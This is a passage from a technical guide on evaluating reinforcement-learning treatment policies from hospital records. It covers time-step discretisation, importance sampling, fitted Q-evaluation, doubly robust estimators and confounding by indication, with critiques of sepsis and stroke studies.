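The lost detail can even reverse the apparent effect of a treatment, as Schulam and Saria (2018) showed with simulated data in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*. Their simulated clinician was more likely to act when recent measurements were low, much as a doctor gives vasopressors for low blood pressure. The researchers averaged the measurements over windows of 1, 10, 20 or 25 time steps, kept every action in full detail, and estimated the action's effect. All the estimates were accurate when the actions did not depend on the measurements,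 but when the dependence was strong, the models with windows of 20 and 25 steps estimated the opposite of the true effect. The simulated clinician had used details that the averages left out, so the models could not separate the effect of the action from the reason for it.

### Keeping the natural intervals

The alternative is to keep each decision at its actual time. A *semi-Markov* model describes a patient's course as a series of decisions separated by unequal gaps, and treats the length of each gap as part of the data. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers commonly reshape medical records to fit fixed intervals, and proposes this framework for learning from them.

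The change to the mathematics is small. If a dose stays in place for n time steps, with rewards p₁ to pₙ along the way, the algorithm learns the value of that dose from

p₁ + γp₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹pₙ + γⁿV(s′),

where s′ is the patient's state at the next decision and V is the expected return from there. An ordinary model has n = 1 everywhere. With ten-minute steps and γ = 0.99, the value of the next state gets a weight of 0.94 after a dose that lasted one hour and 0.89 after one that lasted two.

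This removes both errors in the example, as the third row of the table shows. The state ends at the moment of decision, so it cannot include the reading of 170. It does include the reading of 260, so the trigger still comes before the response.

The method depends on knowing when somebody made a decision, but hospital records often don't show this. A nurse who looks at a reading and leaves the pump alone has made a decision but may record nothing. Frost and Harris treat each glucose measurement as a decision point and attribute to it any change in the insulin rate from 5 minutes before the measurement to 30 minutes after, or until shortly before the next measurement if that comes sooner. If the rate doesn't change, they label the decision "maintain". A nurse who responds after 35 minutes therefore appears to have chosen to do nothing. They also removed changes of more than 5.5 units per hour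 as outliers, which keeps the recommended adjustments modest but may discard some responses to emergencies.

Frost and Harris trained the same networks on the same decisions under both assumptions. One version discounted future rewards by 0.95 at each decision, regardless of the time between decisions, and the other by 0.999 per minute. The two discounts are close after a 70-minute gap, at 0.95 and 0.93, but after eight hours the per-minute discount has fallen to 0.62 while the other is still 0.95. The timing assumption changed the policies' estimated returns, and one of the semi-Markov policies had the highest. These estimates came from past records, so they cannot show which policy would be better for patients.

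As a compromise, developers who want to keep windows can end a window at the moment of treatment and move any later measurements into the next one, as Lu, Shahn and colleagues did in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020). They described this as rare in reinforcement learning. In the example, the window would close at 10:54, with the 260 inside it and the 170 outside. This corrects the order of events, but averages can still hide extremes. Keeping the highest and lowest value in each hour as well as the mean, as Lu and colleagues did, helps.

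### What the distortion costs

Frost and colleagues used their diabetes simulator to test how policies trained on distorted data would treat patients. They simulated 30 patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children, and used 18 for training, 6 for choosing when to stop training and 6 for the final test. They drew each interval between decisions at random, from ten minutes to two hours, instead of allowing a decision every ten minutes.

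A partly trained policy simulated a competent but imperfect clinician and generated 10 million time steps of records, which Frost and colleagues prepared in four ways. One version kept the natural intervals. The interpolated version treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, so a dose held for an hour became six identical decisions. The other two averaged the data over two-hour and four-hour windows, with the one-step shift.

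They trained three algorithms on each version. *Behavioural cloning* imitates the clinician. *Implicit Q-learning* and *conservative Q-learning* search for better treatments while staying close to those in the records. They trained each combination of algorithm and version 50 times, and tested each resulting policy on the six test patients in simulated treatment courses of up to 48 hours.

Both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the stand-in clinician when they learned from natural intervals. Scores dropped with interpolated data, dropped further with two-hour windows and were lowest with four-hour windows. Every algorithm trained on four-hour windows did worse than the clinician whose records it had learned from, and up to 60 per cent worse than the same kind of policy trained on natural intervals. This percentage is based on a scale where random treatment scores 0 and the best policy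 scores 1, so it is not a change in deaths or injuries. The imitation policies failed most severely. After training on windowed data, nearly all their simulated courses ended early because glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dL.

The interpolated data had the events in the right order, so causal inversion cannot explain the lower scores of the policies trained on it. Frost and colleagues suggest that these policies learn to choose doses as if they can be corrected ten minutes later, and a dose that is safe for ten minutes may be dangerous if it runs for two hours. But the policies also did worse than expected when they could decide every ten minutes. The proposed reason is that splitting one decision into twelve creates more chances for an error, and each error can take the patient further from anything in the training data.

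Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model on past records to predict a policy's return before use, and compared its predictions with results in the simulator. The predictions were reasonably accurate for Q-learning policies trained on natural or interpolated data. For policies trained on windowed data, they were 1.5 to 3 times too good, which is the most worrying result for a validator. The evaluation used the same distorted records as the training, so it contained the same errors about insulin's effects. A committee that saw only these estimates could have approved a trial of a policy that was worse than existing care.

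It is uncertain how far this carries over to hospitals. The main weakness is that the simulated clinician acted at random intervals, and so no sooner when a patient was deteriorating. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* notes that real decision times depend on how worried the clinician is. A short gap between decisions is therefore itself a sign of trouble. Frost and colleagues chose a uniform distribution so that the uncertainty would not depend on the window length, and acknowledge that it is not clinically realistic. The intervals also made four-hour windows a severe test, because they averaged 65 minutes and each window mixed three or four decisions. A treatment that changes twice a day would probably lose less.

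The simulator also gave the policies very few measurements, so they had little else to rely on when averaging removed information. A policy with 40 vital signs and laboratory values might recover some of that information. All three algorithms were *model-free*, meaning they learn the value of treatments directly, without first building a model of how patients change. The experiment did not cover methods like the AI Clinician, which builds a table of such changes. The size of the losses may therefore be specific to this simulation, but Frost and colleagues counted the inversions in real records.

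### Whether shorter steps are enough

One simple remedy might be to shorten the windows. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) tested this on the records of 18,377 intensive-care stays, using steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. They used the one-step shift throughout and defined fluid doses per hour, so a given dose level meant the same rate at every step length.

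Policies with different time steps are hard to compare because each is normally tested on its own version of the data, so Sun and Tang tested every policy on all four versions. They converted a four-hour decision into four identical one-hour decisions, and repeated a one-hour decision to fill a longer step. Survival earned 100 points and death none, so a score of 95 corresponds to an estimated survival rate of 95 per cent. The clinicians scored 94.1. The table gives the results for the more stable of two training methods. The effective sample size, in brackets, is the number of equally weighted patients who would provide as much information as the reweighted ones.

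| Policy's step | 1-hour test data | 2-hour test data | 4-hour test data | 8-hour test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 93.5 (74) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (341) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 95.2 (81) | 94.9 (163) | 94.1 (327) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 91.4 (45) | 94.9 (162) | 92.7 (311) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 91.8 (81) | 94.4 (144) | 94.1 (306) |

Sun and Tang conclude that time steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable performance overall, but the evidence is modest. A four-hour policy scored highest, though its score was based on the equivalent of only 26 patients. On four-hour data, the choice of step made little difference, and most of the confidence intervals overlap. The ranking changed again with the other training method.

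Two features of the design also make the comparison harder to interpret. Sun and Tang discounted by 0.99 per step at every step length, so a reward 72 hours away kept 48 per cent of its weight with one-hour steps and 91 per cent with eight-hour steps. The policies therefore had somewhat different objectives as well as different windows. All the scores also came from windowed records, the kind of evidence that proved too optimistic in the diabetes simulator, so they could not show whether inversions made a treatment look better or worse than it was.

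Lu and colleagues point out that shorter steps bring the state closer to the moment of decision but can make the learned policy unstable when data are limited. Shorter steps also give a policy more opportunities to depart from what the clinicians did, which leaves fewer comparable patients. In the table, the effective sample size for one-hour policies falls from 341 on eight-hour data to 48 on one-hour data. Even one-hour windows would invert most insulin decisions, so shortening the step adds these drawbacks without solving the original problem.

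### What a reviewer should ask to see

The most useful document shows one patient's original timeline next to the rows that the software made from it. The reviewer should choose a patient who had a sudden change and a quick response, then find the trigger, the treatment and the first measurement afterwards in the rows. This takes a few minutes and needs no knowledge of machine learning. Checking a dozen such patients, including some with low glucose or low blood pressure, should expose any systematic error in the order of events.

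The developers should also supply the following:

- **The window length and the pairing rule, in writing.** Published accounts can be ambiguous. Frost and colleagues list one 2025 sepsis study as using four-hour windows, and Sun and Tang list the same study under one hour.
- **The time at which each value became available.** A laboratory may record when a nurse drew the blood, although the result reached the ward an hour later. A state that uses the earlier time contains information that nobody had.
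- **The delay between trigger and response for each drug,** with the share of pairs that fall in one window. If that share is high, the one-step shift is unsafe for that drug.
- **A count of what averaging removed.** This means the number of dangerously high or low values that no longer appear, and the number of windows that merge two or more treatment changes.
- **Results at other step lengths, for the same patients.** The discount has to be adjusted so that an outcome three days away keeps the same weight. The developers should also list the patients they excluded because their stay was shorter than one step, since some of them may have died quickly.
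- **An evaluation on records with their natural timing,** even if the policy learned from windows. Where a simulator exists, the intervals in it should come from real records and should shorten when patients deteriorate.
- **The timing of advice in actual use.** If the software learned from decisions four hours apart and nurses will consult it at every glucose check, the developers have to show that it is safe at that pace. They also have to show what happens when the next check is late and a dose meant for one hour runs for three.

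## Estimating a policy's effect from past patients

Once the reward is sound and the records are correctly timed, an analyst can begin off-policy evaluation. The analyst can reweight the past patients to resemble a group treated under the new policy, train a model to predict the policy's return, or combine the two methods.

All of these methods depend on two conditions. First, the records must contain whatever influenced both the clinicians' choice of treatment and the patient's outcome. Otherwise the estimate mixes the effect of a treatment with the reasons for giving it. Second, the records must have *support*, meaning enough similar patients who received the treatment the new policy recommends.

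### Reweighting the patients

*Importance sampling* starts with a ratio for each decision:

ρ = π(a | s) / b(a | s)

Here s is the patient's state and a is the treatment the clinicians gave. π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy would give that treatment in that state, and b(a | s) is the probability that clinicians would. Multiplying the ratios for all of patient i's decisions gives the patient's weight, wᵢ. If Gᵢ is the patient's return and n the number of patients, the ordinary estimate of the new policy's value is

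V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the total weight instead:

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

The *effective sample size* measures how evenly the weight is spread:

ESS = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

If all n weights are equal, this comes to n. If one patient has all the weight, it comes to 1.

In an invented example, five patients each have one dosing decision, and survival earns +100 and death −100. Clinicians gave patient A's dose to one in eight patients like A, and the new policy would always give it, so A's weight is 1 ÷ 0.125 = 8. Patients D and E received doses that the new policy would never give.

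| Patient | Weight | Return | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +100 | +800 |
| B | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| C | 0.5 | −100 | −50 |
| D | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| E | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Total | 9.5 | −100 | +650 |

The clinicians' average return is −100 ÷ 5 = −20, or two survivors out of five. Ordinary importance sampling gives the new policy an average return of 650 ÷ 5 = +130, which is impossible because no patient can score above +100. The weighted version gives 650 ÷ 9.5 = +68, or 84 per cent survival. This apparently large improvement is based on an effective sample size of 90.25 ÷ 65.25, or 1.4 patients. If patient A had died, the weighted estimate would have been −100.

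The ordinary estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the study, but its estimate from a single study can be far off. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried it on a sepsis policy whose true value had to lie between −100 and +100. Its estimates fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude. Weighted estimates stay within the range and vary less, but they have some bias, which shrinks as the number of patients grows.

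A *per-decision* version weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps with insulin dosing, where there is a reward for every glucose reading, but does little for sepsis policies whose only reward comes at the end.

Both versions need b, which nobody knows, so analysts estimate it from the same records. Small errors in the estimate multiply across decisions, so if the estimated probabilities are 10 per cent too low at each of 14 decisions, the patient's weight is more than four times too large.

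### Why long courses leave so few patients

The AI Clinician's patients had an average of 14.4 four-hour steps, according to the 2019 reply by Komorowski and colleagues. If a policy recommends a single dose at each step and agrees with the clinicians half the time, independently at each step, the chance that it matches all 14 of a patient's steps is 0.5¹⁴, or one in 16,384. Patients who don't match throughout have a weight of zero. Even with 90 per cent agreement, only 23 per cent of patients would match throughout.

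Real agreement is less random than this, and the patients who match are unusual. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, and on average only 25 of them had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, against 13 for the whole group. The researchers also tried the policy most favourable to the method, which always picks the clinicians' most common choice. It matched 167 patients, who stayed for 6 intervals on average. (They call these counts the effective sample size. The formula above can only give the same number or a smaller one.)

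In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments. When a policy resembles current care, more past patients' records can be used to estimate its effect.

Analysts often *soften* a policy to avoid zero weights. Komorowski and colleagues assumed in 2018 that the AI Clinician's recommended dose would be given 99 per cent of the time and that the other 24 dose combinations would share the remaining 1 per cent. Every patient then has some weight, but a dose that differs from the recommendation gets only about 1/2,400 of the weight of a matching dose that clinicians choose equally often. This softening makes the number of non-zero weights meaningless and barely changes the effective sample size. Sun and Tang softened more strongly, by letting the clinicians'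 policy choose 10 per cent of the time. That retains more patients, but the estimate then describes a mixture of the two policies.

### Predicting the return instead

*Fitted Q-evaluation* needs no patient to match the policy throughout. It trains a model, Q(s, a), to predict the return if a patient in state s receives treatment a now and the new policy chooses every treatment after that. The training target for each recorded step is

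r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward after the step, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over every treatment a′ that the policy might give there. The analyst starts with a rough guess for Q, computes the targets, trains the model to predict them, and repeats until the predictions settle. The policy's estimated value is the average, over patients' first states, of the predicted return for the treatments it would choose.

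Suppose a clinician followed the policy on a patient's first day and departed from it on the second. Importance sampling discards this patient if the policy would never have given the second day's dose. Fitted Q-evaluation still uses the data from the first day and predicts what would have followed under the policy from other patients who received the recommended dose in a similar state.

This requires a state that captures what matters in the patient's history, and a model that can represent how outcomes depend on it. Where nobody received the recommended dose, the model extrapolates, and you can't tell this from its output. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) saw how this can mislead a learning algorithm when their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high organ-failure scores. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died,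 so the records held little evidence against leaving them untreated. An evaluation model trained on those records can make the same mistake.

The same researchers also evaluated their policy by building a table of patient transitions and calculating the return from it. The estimate, about +70, was too high to be plausible. They discounted rewards by 0.95 per step, so the reward of 100 for survival was worth only 100 × 0.95¹³ = 51 after the average course of 13 steps. To reach 70, a policy would have to save every patient and cut the average course to about seven steps.

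### Combining the two

A *doubly robust* estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses the reweighted patients to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over patients of

V̂(s) + w × [G − Q̂(s, a)].

V̂(s) is the model's predicted return under the new policy, Q̂(s, a) is its prediction for the treatment the patient received, and G is what happened. The bracket is therefore the model's error for that patient. For a course of several decisions, the analyst works backwards from the last one with

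Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × [rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)],

where t numbers the decisions and D is zero after the end of the course. The estimate is the average of D₁ over all patients.

Suppose the model predicts an average of +20 for the five patients above under the new policy, and +80, −60 and −60 for the treatments that A, B and C received. The weighted errors are 8 × 20, 1 × (−40) and 0.5 × (−40), which add up to 100. Dividing by five gives a correction of +20, which raises the estimate from +20 to +40.

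The name refers to a guarantee that, with large samples, the estimate is right if either the clinicians' probabilities or the model's predictions are right. The data must still include patients who received the recommended treatments, and the guarantee is of little use with 1.4 effective patients. If A had died, the same calculation would have given −280. A variant that divides the corrections by the total weight is more stable, but it would still have given −138.

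In experiments by Gottesman and colleagues, the weighted doubly robust estimator gave the learned policy a higher value than the clinicians' policy, but a weighted estimator that used no model showed no such advantage. They attribute the difference partly to the model's overly optimistic predictions, which carry over into the doubly robust estimate.

Adding more patients does not fix a poor description of the patient's state. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that for a single decision, merging different patient histories into one record can leave the policy's value undetermined however many records there are. The merging is harmless only if the ratio ρ for each treatment is the same for all the histories that share a record. For example, a cluster might combine newly admitted patients with patients who have had two days of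 fluid. If clinicians treat the two groups differently, the ratio for a policy based only on the cluster will usually differ between the groups.

| Estimator | What has to be right | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | The clinicians' probabilities | One or two decisions with known probabilities, as in a randomised trial |
| Weighted importance sampling | The clinicians' probabilities | Short courses and a policy close to current care |
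| Fitted Q-evaluation | The state description and the model | Long courses, if similar patients received the recommended dose at each step |
| Doubly robust | Either the probabilities or the model | Fairly even weights, or as a check on fitted Q-evaluation |

### The policy of giving no drugs

The best-known dispute over these estimates concerns a chart in the AI Clinician paper. It shows the estimated values of four policies across 500 versions of the model: the clinicians' policy, the AI policy, random doses, and no drugs. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most versions the no-drug policy scored higher than the clinicians' policy. They asked how withholding treatment from patients with sepsis could be better on average, and suspected a problem with the model or the evaluation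 method.

They argued that importance sampling gives almost no weight to patients whose actual treatment differed greatly from what the AI would have chosen. If the AI departs from the clinicians' decisions in difficult cases, its evaluation could therefore largely exclude those cases. Some of those patients die despite good care, and their deaths lower the clinicians' measured performance but barely affect the AI's.

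Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for the no-drug policy excludes every patient who received a drug, so "it only evaluates the healthiest patients". They denied that the AI policy benefits from the same bias. The AI policy recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave, and they argued that a strong bias towards healthy, untreated patients would have led it to recommend no drugs.

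Their explanation of the no-drug result is right, and Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had described the same effect in a 2018 paper. But the result also shows that the estimator can rank an indefensible policy above the clinicians without any sign of a problem in the score. Reweighting should in principle prevent this. Clinicians rarely withhold drugs from very sick patients, so any untreated ones should receive enormous weights and represent the rest. However, the records may contain no such patients, or the few they contain may differ in ways the state does not describe. This problem affects every policy that departs from current care, including the AI Clinician's.

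The defence of the AI policy is weaker because it rests on a confusion between learning and evaluation. The algorithm had learned its doses before the developers used importance sampling to score the candidate models, so the doses reveal little about which patients dominate the score. (Jeter and colleagues make a similar mistake when they write that training favoured actions matching the clinicians'.) Better evidence would be the effective sample size for the AI policy, with a description of the patients who receive most of the weight. The 2018 experiments that produced the 25 short-stay patients used the same Boston database and a similar learned policy, which suggests that the problem is not confined to the policy of giving no drugs.

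The published median estimates for the test hospitals were 56.9 for the clinicians and 84.5 for the AI policy. With a discount of 0.99 per step and courses of 14.4 steps, survival is worth about 86.5 points. The clinicians' estimate therefore implies a mortality of 17 per cent, close to the 16.4 per cent recorded in those hospitals. The AI policy's estimate implies a mortality of about 1 per cent, which is not credible for sepsis in intensive care. If the heavily weighted patients had courses of only four steps, the same estimate would imply 6 per cent, but those patients would not be typical. These percentages are rough because course lengths in the test hospitals may have differed from 14.4 steps.

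The estimate was also sensitive to how the developers grouped patients into states. When Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI policy fixed and re-estimated the clinicians' behaviour with 500 clusterings, the AI policy's lower confidence bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4 per cent of them. In the other third, the data did not separate the two policies.

### Choosing among candidate policies

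Developers usually train many policies and use off-policy evaluation to pick one. In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) tested how well four estimators did this on a simulated sepsis task, where they could run each policy to learn its true value. Fitted Q-evaluation ranked the policies best, but it was slow because every candidate needs its own model. Weighted importance sampling needs only one model of the clinicians' behaviour for all candidates. They therefore proposed using a faster estimator to discard weak candidates and a more accurate one to choose among the rest.

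That study influenced later practice, but it was about ranking policies. An estimator can rank policies correctly while overrating all of them, so a hospital that needs to know whether the best policy is better than current care can't rely on the ranking alone.

Choosing the policy with the highest score also favours lucky estimates. Among Sun and Tang's candidate policies, estimated survival approached 100 per cent as the effective sample size shrank. Mortality in their data was only 5.9 per cent, so a group of ten patients has a 54 per cent chance of containing no deaths, and a policy judged on a group without deaths looks perfect. They therefore set a minimum effective sample size before choosing a policy, but acknowledge picking the cutoffs by hand. One policy from their less stable training method still reached the final test with a score of 96.9 and an effective sample size of 2.2.

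Even their better-supported results involve very few deaths. On one-hour data, the one-hour policy's lead of 1.7 percentage points over the clinicians amounts to less than one death among its 48 effective patients.

### What recent studies report

Sepsis studies from 2026 report more of the evidence behind their scores. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports diagnostics for the importance weights of 500 test patients alongside fitted Q-evaluation. The effective sample size is 500 for the clinicians' own policy, as expected, but only 1.0 for both a random policy and a neural network policy. Under the neural network policy, one patient has 99.98 per cent of the total weight.

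This happened even though the researchers capped every single-step ratio at 20, which affected 17.6 per cent of the neural network's steps. Capping cannot help much in a long course, because five ratios of 20 already multiply to 3.2 million. The researchers correctly note that this effective sample size is distinct from the number of patients used to fit the Q model, and that it sets no reliability threshold for that model. But a value of 1.0 still means that the policy's courses hardly resemble any real patient's. The Q model must then base its prediction on fragments of patients' courses, and a reader needs to know how many patients supported each fragment. The researchers also state that their values do not estimate changes in mortality.

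(The problem is not limited to small datasets. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, had an effective sample size of 94 among 44,894 patients.)

Agreement between estimators is helpful but easy to over-read. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, report a higher value for their policy than for the clinicians on all three measures:

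| Estimator | Learned policy | Clinicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 | 0.30 |

The clinicians' column is more informative because their true average return can be calculated from the records. Two of the estimators give about twice the value of the third. Unless they use different scales, this gap of about nine points means that at least one is wrong by more than four points, while the claimed benefit is less than one point. Zhao advises treating agreement between estimators as a diagnostic, because they share assumptions. If the records omit why doctors gave a drug, all three estimators can be wrong in the same direction.

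### Doses that clinicians rarely gave

No estimator can learn from treatments that are missing from the records, but an analyst can show how much the missing information matters. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, did this for ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment that other researchers built from hospital records for comparing policies. Its 713 patient states and 25 treatments make 17,825 combinations, of which only 2,238 occurred more than 20 times in the records. For the rest, the builders assumed that the treatment has the average effect of the better-documented treatments in that state.

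The software can instead make the pessimistic assumption that any rarely recorded treatment leads to death. This lowers estimated survival from 78.0 to 0.8 per cent under random treatment, and from 78.2 to 41.6 per cent under the clinicians' own policy. The clinicians' figure falls because nearly half of the simulated patients under their policy receive at least one of these rare treatments.

Alif and colleagues propose reporting both figures as a range. The pessimistic figure is a true lower limit, given the benchmark's documented combinations, because no outcome is worse than death. The other is an upper limit only if rare treatments do no better than the usual treatments they are averaged from. One policy reliably beats another if its lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit. This test settled 46.3 per cent of comparisons in which at least one of the two policies used rare treatments.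 Without the assumption about rare treatments, it settled 6.6 per cent, and in a separate set of 19 policies none could be shown to beat the clinicians or even random treatment.

The researchers checked the method on a sepsis simulator with known answers. None of 152,237 settled comparisons was wrong when the method used exact figures for the documented treatments, but about one in ten settled comparisons was wrong when it used figures estimated from simulated records, as it would have to with real patients. The range therefore accounts for missing treatments but not for sampling error, which a validator has to add separately.

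### The least a report should contain

A reader deciding whether a policy deserves further testing should expect the following.

- **Several estimators, tested on the clinicians first.** At least one should use weights and one a model. Each should reproduce the clinicians' known return before anyone trusts it on a new policy. The report should also convert every value into an implied mortality, which exposes impossible claims.

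- **The effective sample size and who supplies it.** The report should give the largest weight, the results before and after softening or capping, and a comparison of the heavily weighted patients with the whole group. If they were less ill or stayed a quarter as long, the estimate describes them and not the patients the hospital will treat.

- **Intervals that include the main sources of error.** Analysts usually *bootstrap*: they draw many random samples from the same patients, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the estimate each time. For the five invented patients, the 95 per cent interval runs from −100 to +100. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a narrow interval above current practice points to safe deployment, but that is too generous. If all the matching patients survived, every resample gives a perfect score and the interval has no width. Model-based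 intervals can also be too narrow. In 10 of 16 comparisons for Sun and Tang's more stable policies, the fitted Q-evaluation estimate falls outside its own 95 per cent interval. Where doses lack support, the report should add a range like the one Alif and colleagues propose.

- **Simple baselines.** These should include no treatment, random treatment, the clinicians' most common choice and a written protocol. In more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) found that random baselines sometimes beat learned policies, depending on the reward and the evaluation method. If giving no treatment scores well in severe sepsis, the evaluation has failed and its verdict on the learned policy is worthless too.

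- **Results by subgroup.** Severity matters most, followed by age, kidney function and other conditions that change the right dose. Each subgroup needs its own effective sample size. Twenty-five matching patients divided among five levels of severity leave an average of five in each, and probably fewer among the sickest. For a subgroup that small, the report should state that the records cannot provide an estimate.

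## Checking whether an apparent benefit is real

A policy can score well on several estimators, with an adequate effective sample size, and still be no better than current care. Doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, and sicker patients die more often, so an aggressive treatment looks worse than it is. This bias, called *confounding by indication*, can make a policy that avoids the treatment look like an improvement.

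### A drug that does nothing

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill. Its doctors give a drug to one in five of the mildly ill patients and four in five of the severely ill ones. The drug has no effect.

| Patients | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
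| All | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

Among patients of equal severity, the drug makes no difference, but in the bottom row, patients who received it died more than twice as often. An algorithm without data on severity would learn to withhold the drug, and an evaluation on the same records would predict that mortality would fall from the current 25 per cent to 16, when in fact it would not change.

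A useful drug can look harmful in the same way. Suppose the drug does help severe patients, and 50 of the 100 untreated ones had died instead of 40. The evaluation would predict that mortality would fall from 26 per cent to 18 per cent if nobody received the drug, when it would actually rise to 30 per cent.

If the records include severity, any of the estimators described earlier can correct the error. Importance sampling gives each treated mild patient a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 and each treated severe patient a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and mortality in the first version of the table comes to 25 per cent with or without the drug. If the records omit severity, every patient seems to have had an even chance of treatment, so all the weights are 2 and importance sampling returns 34 and 16 per cent again. Fitted Q-evaluation predicts the same figures because its data don't distinguish mild patients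 from severe ones. A doubly robust estimator also fails, because both its probabilities and its model are wrong.

Hospital records omit many reasons for treatment, such as how ill a patient looks. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that reinforcement learning assumes no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true". For example, when the family and doctors of a dying patient agree to stop active treatment, the vasopressor dose falls while lactate climbs. If the data omit that agreement, they show only doctors lowering the dose as the patient gets worse. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, found a sepsis model that reduced vasopressors as lactate rose, against treatment guidelines. They warn that fitted Q-evaluation cannot detect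 a model that has copied the withdrawal of treatment.

### The Korean stroke registry

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, by Kihun Rhee of the Korean medical AI company JLK, describes an apparent success that later disappeared. The data cover 44,894 patients admitted to 20 hospitals from April 2018 onwards with ischaemic strokes, which are caused by a blocked artery. The policy chose among six regimens made up of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. Rhee tried five families of algorithm and 14 rewards. All five families were tested under one common reward, and none showed an improvement over the clinicians. Rhee tested the later rewards with only one algorithm, conservative Q-learning.

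The standard reward was based on the modified Rankin Scale three months after the stroke, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). It divided the score by −6, subtracted 0.3 for a death and added 0.1 for a near-complete recovery. A second version also subtracted 0.2 if the patient had deteriorated sharply within 72 hours. With that version, fitted Q-evaluation estimated the policy's value to be 0.0101 higher than the clinicians' (p = 0.0002). The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to 0.06 points on the Rankin Scale, where one point is the smallest difference that researchers usually consider important.

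Rhee then removed initial severity from the reward. A separate model predicted each patient's three-month score from 743 facts, none of them about treatment, and the new reward counted only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. For example, a patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends at 4 receives 0 under the new reward instead of −0.67. A milder patient with a predicted score of 1 who ends at 2 receives −0.17 instead of −0.33. The second patient received the higher value under the old reward despite doing worse than predicted. Rhee adjusted the deterioration penalty in the same way.

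| Reward | Estimated gain over clinicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month score, standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| With deterioration penalty | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Severity removed from the final score only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Severity removed from score and penalty | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| One-year score, standard | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
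| One-year score, severity removed | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

With severity removed from both parts of the reward, p was 0.291. Rhee concludes that the raw score reflected how ill patients were on arrival so strongly that differences in initial illness looked like a benefit of treatment in the evaluation.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The predicted score is fixed before treatment begins, so a given patient has the same score under either policy. Subtracting it should leave the difference between the policies unchanged, so a real gain, measured exactly, would have remained. The gain disappeared, which suggests that the evaluation model never properly separated severity from treatment, even with 421 variables describing each patient.

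#### Why the sensitivity check missed it

Rhee had also calculated an *E-value*, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a result away. If R is the ratio of risks between two groups, inverted if it is below 1, then

E = R + √[R × (R − 1)].

An E-value of 2 means that the hidden factor would have to be associated with a doubling of both the chance of treatment and the risk of the outcome. The check covers only factors missing from the data. The stroke policy's E-value of 18.37 appears to rule out almost any such factor, but initial severity was in the data, and the error came from the reward, which the E-value does not examine.

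The calculation was also doubtful. The E-value formula needs a risk ratio, R, which a policy's gain is not, so Rhee substituted R = exp(gain ÷ standard error). This measures the precision of the estimate more than the size of the effect. The same gain has an E-value of 18, 36 or 302, depending on how many of the repeated evaluations count as independent. A common conversion for continuous outcomes uses the difference measured in standard deviations and would give an E-value of about 1.2, meaning that a weak hidden factor could explain the gain. A validator who sees a large E-value should ask how the analyst obtained R.

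#### Other warnings in the same data

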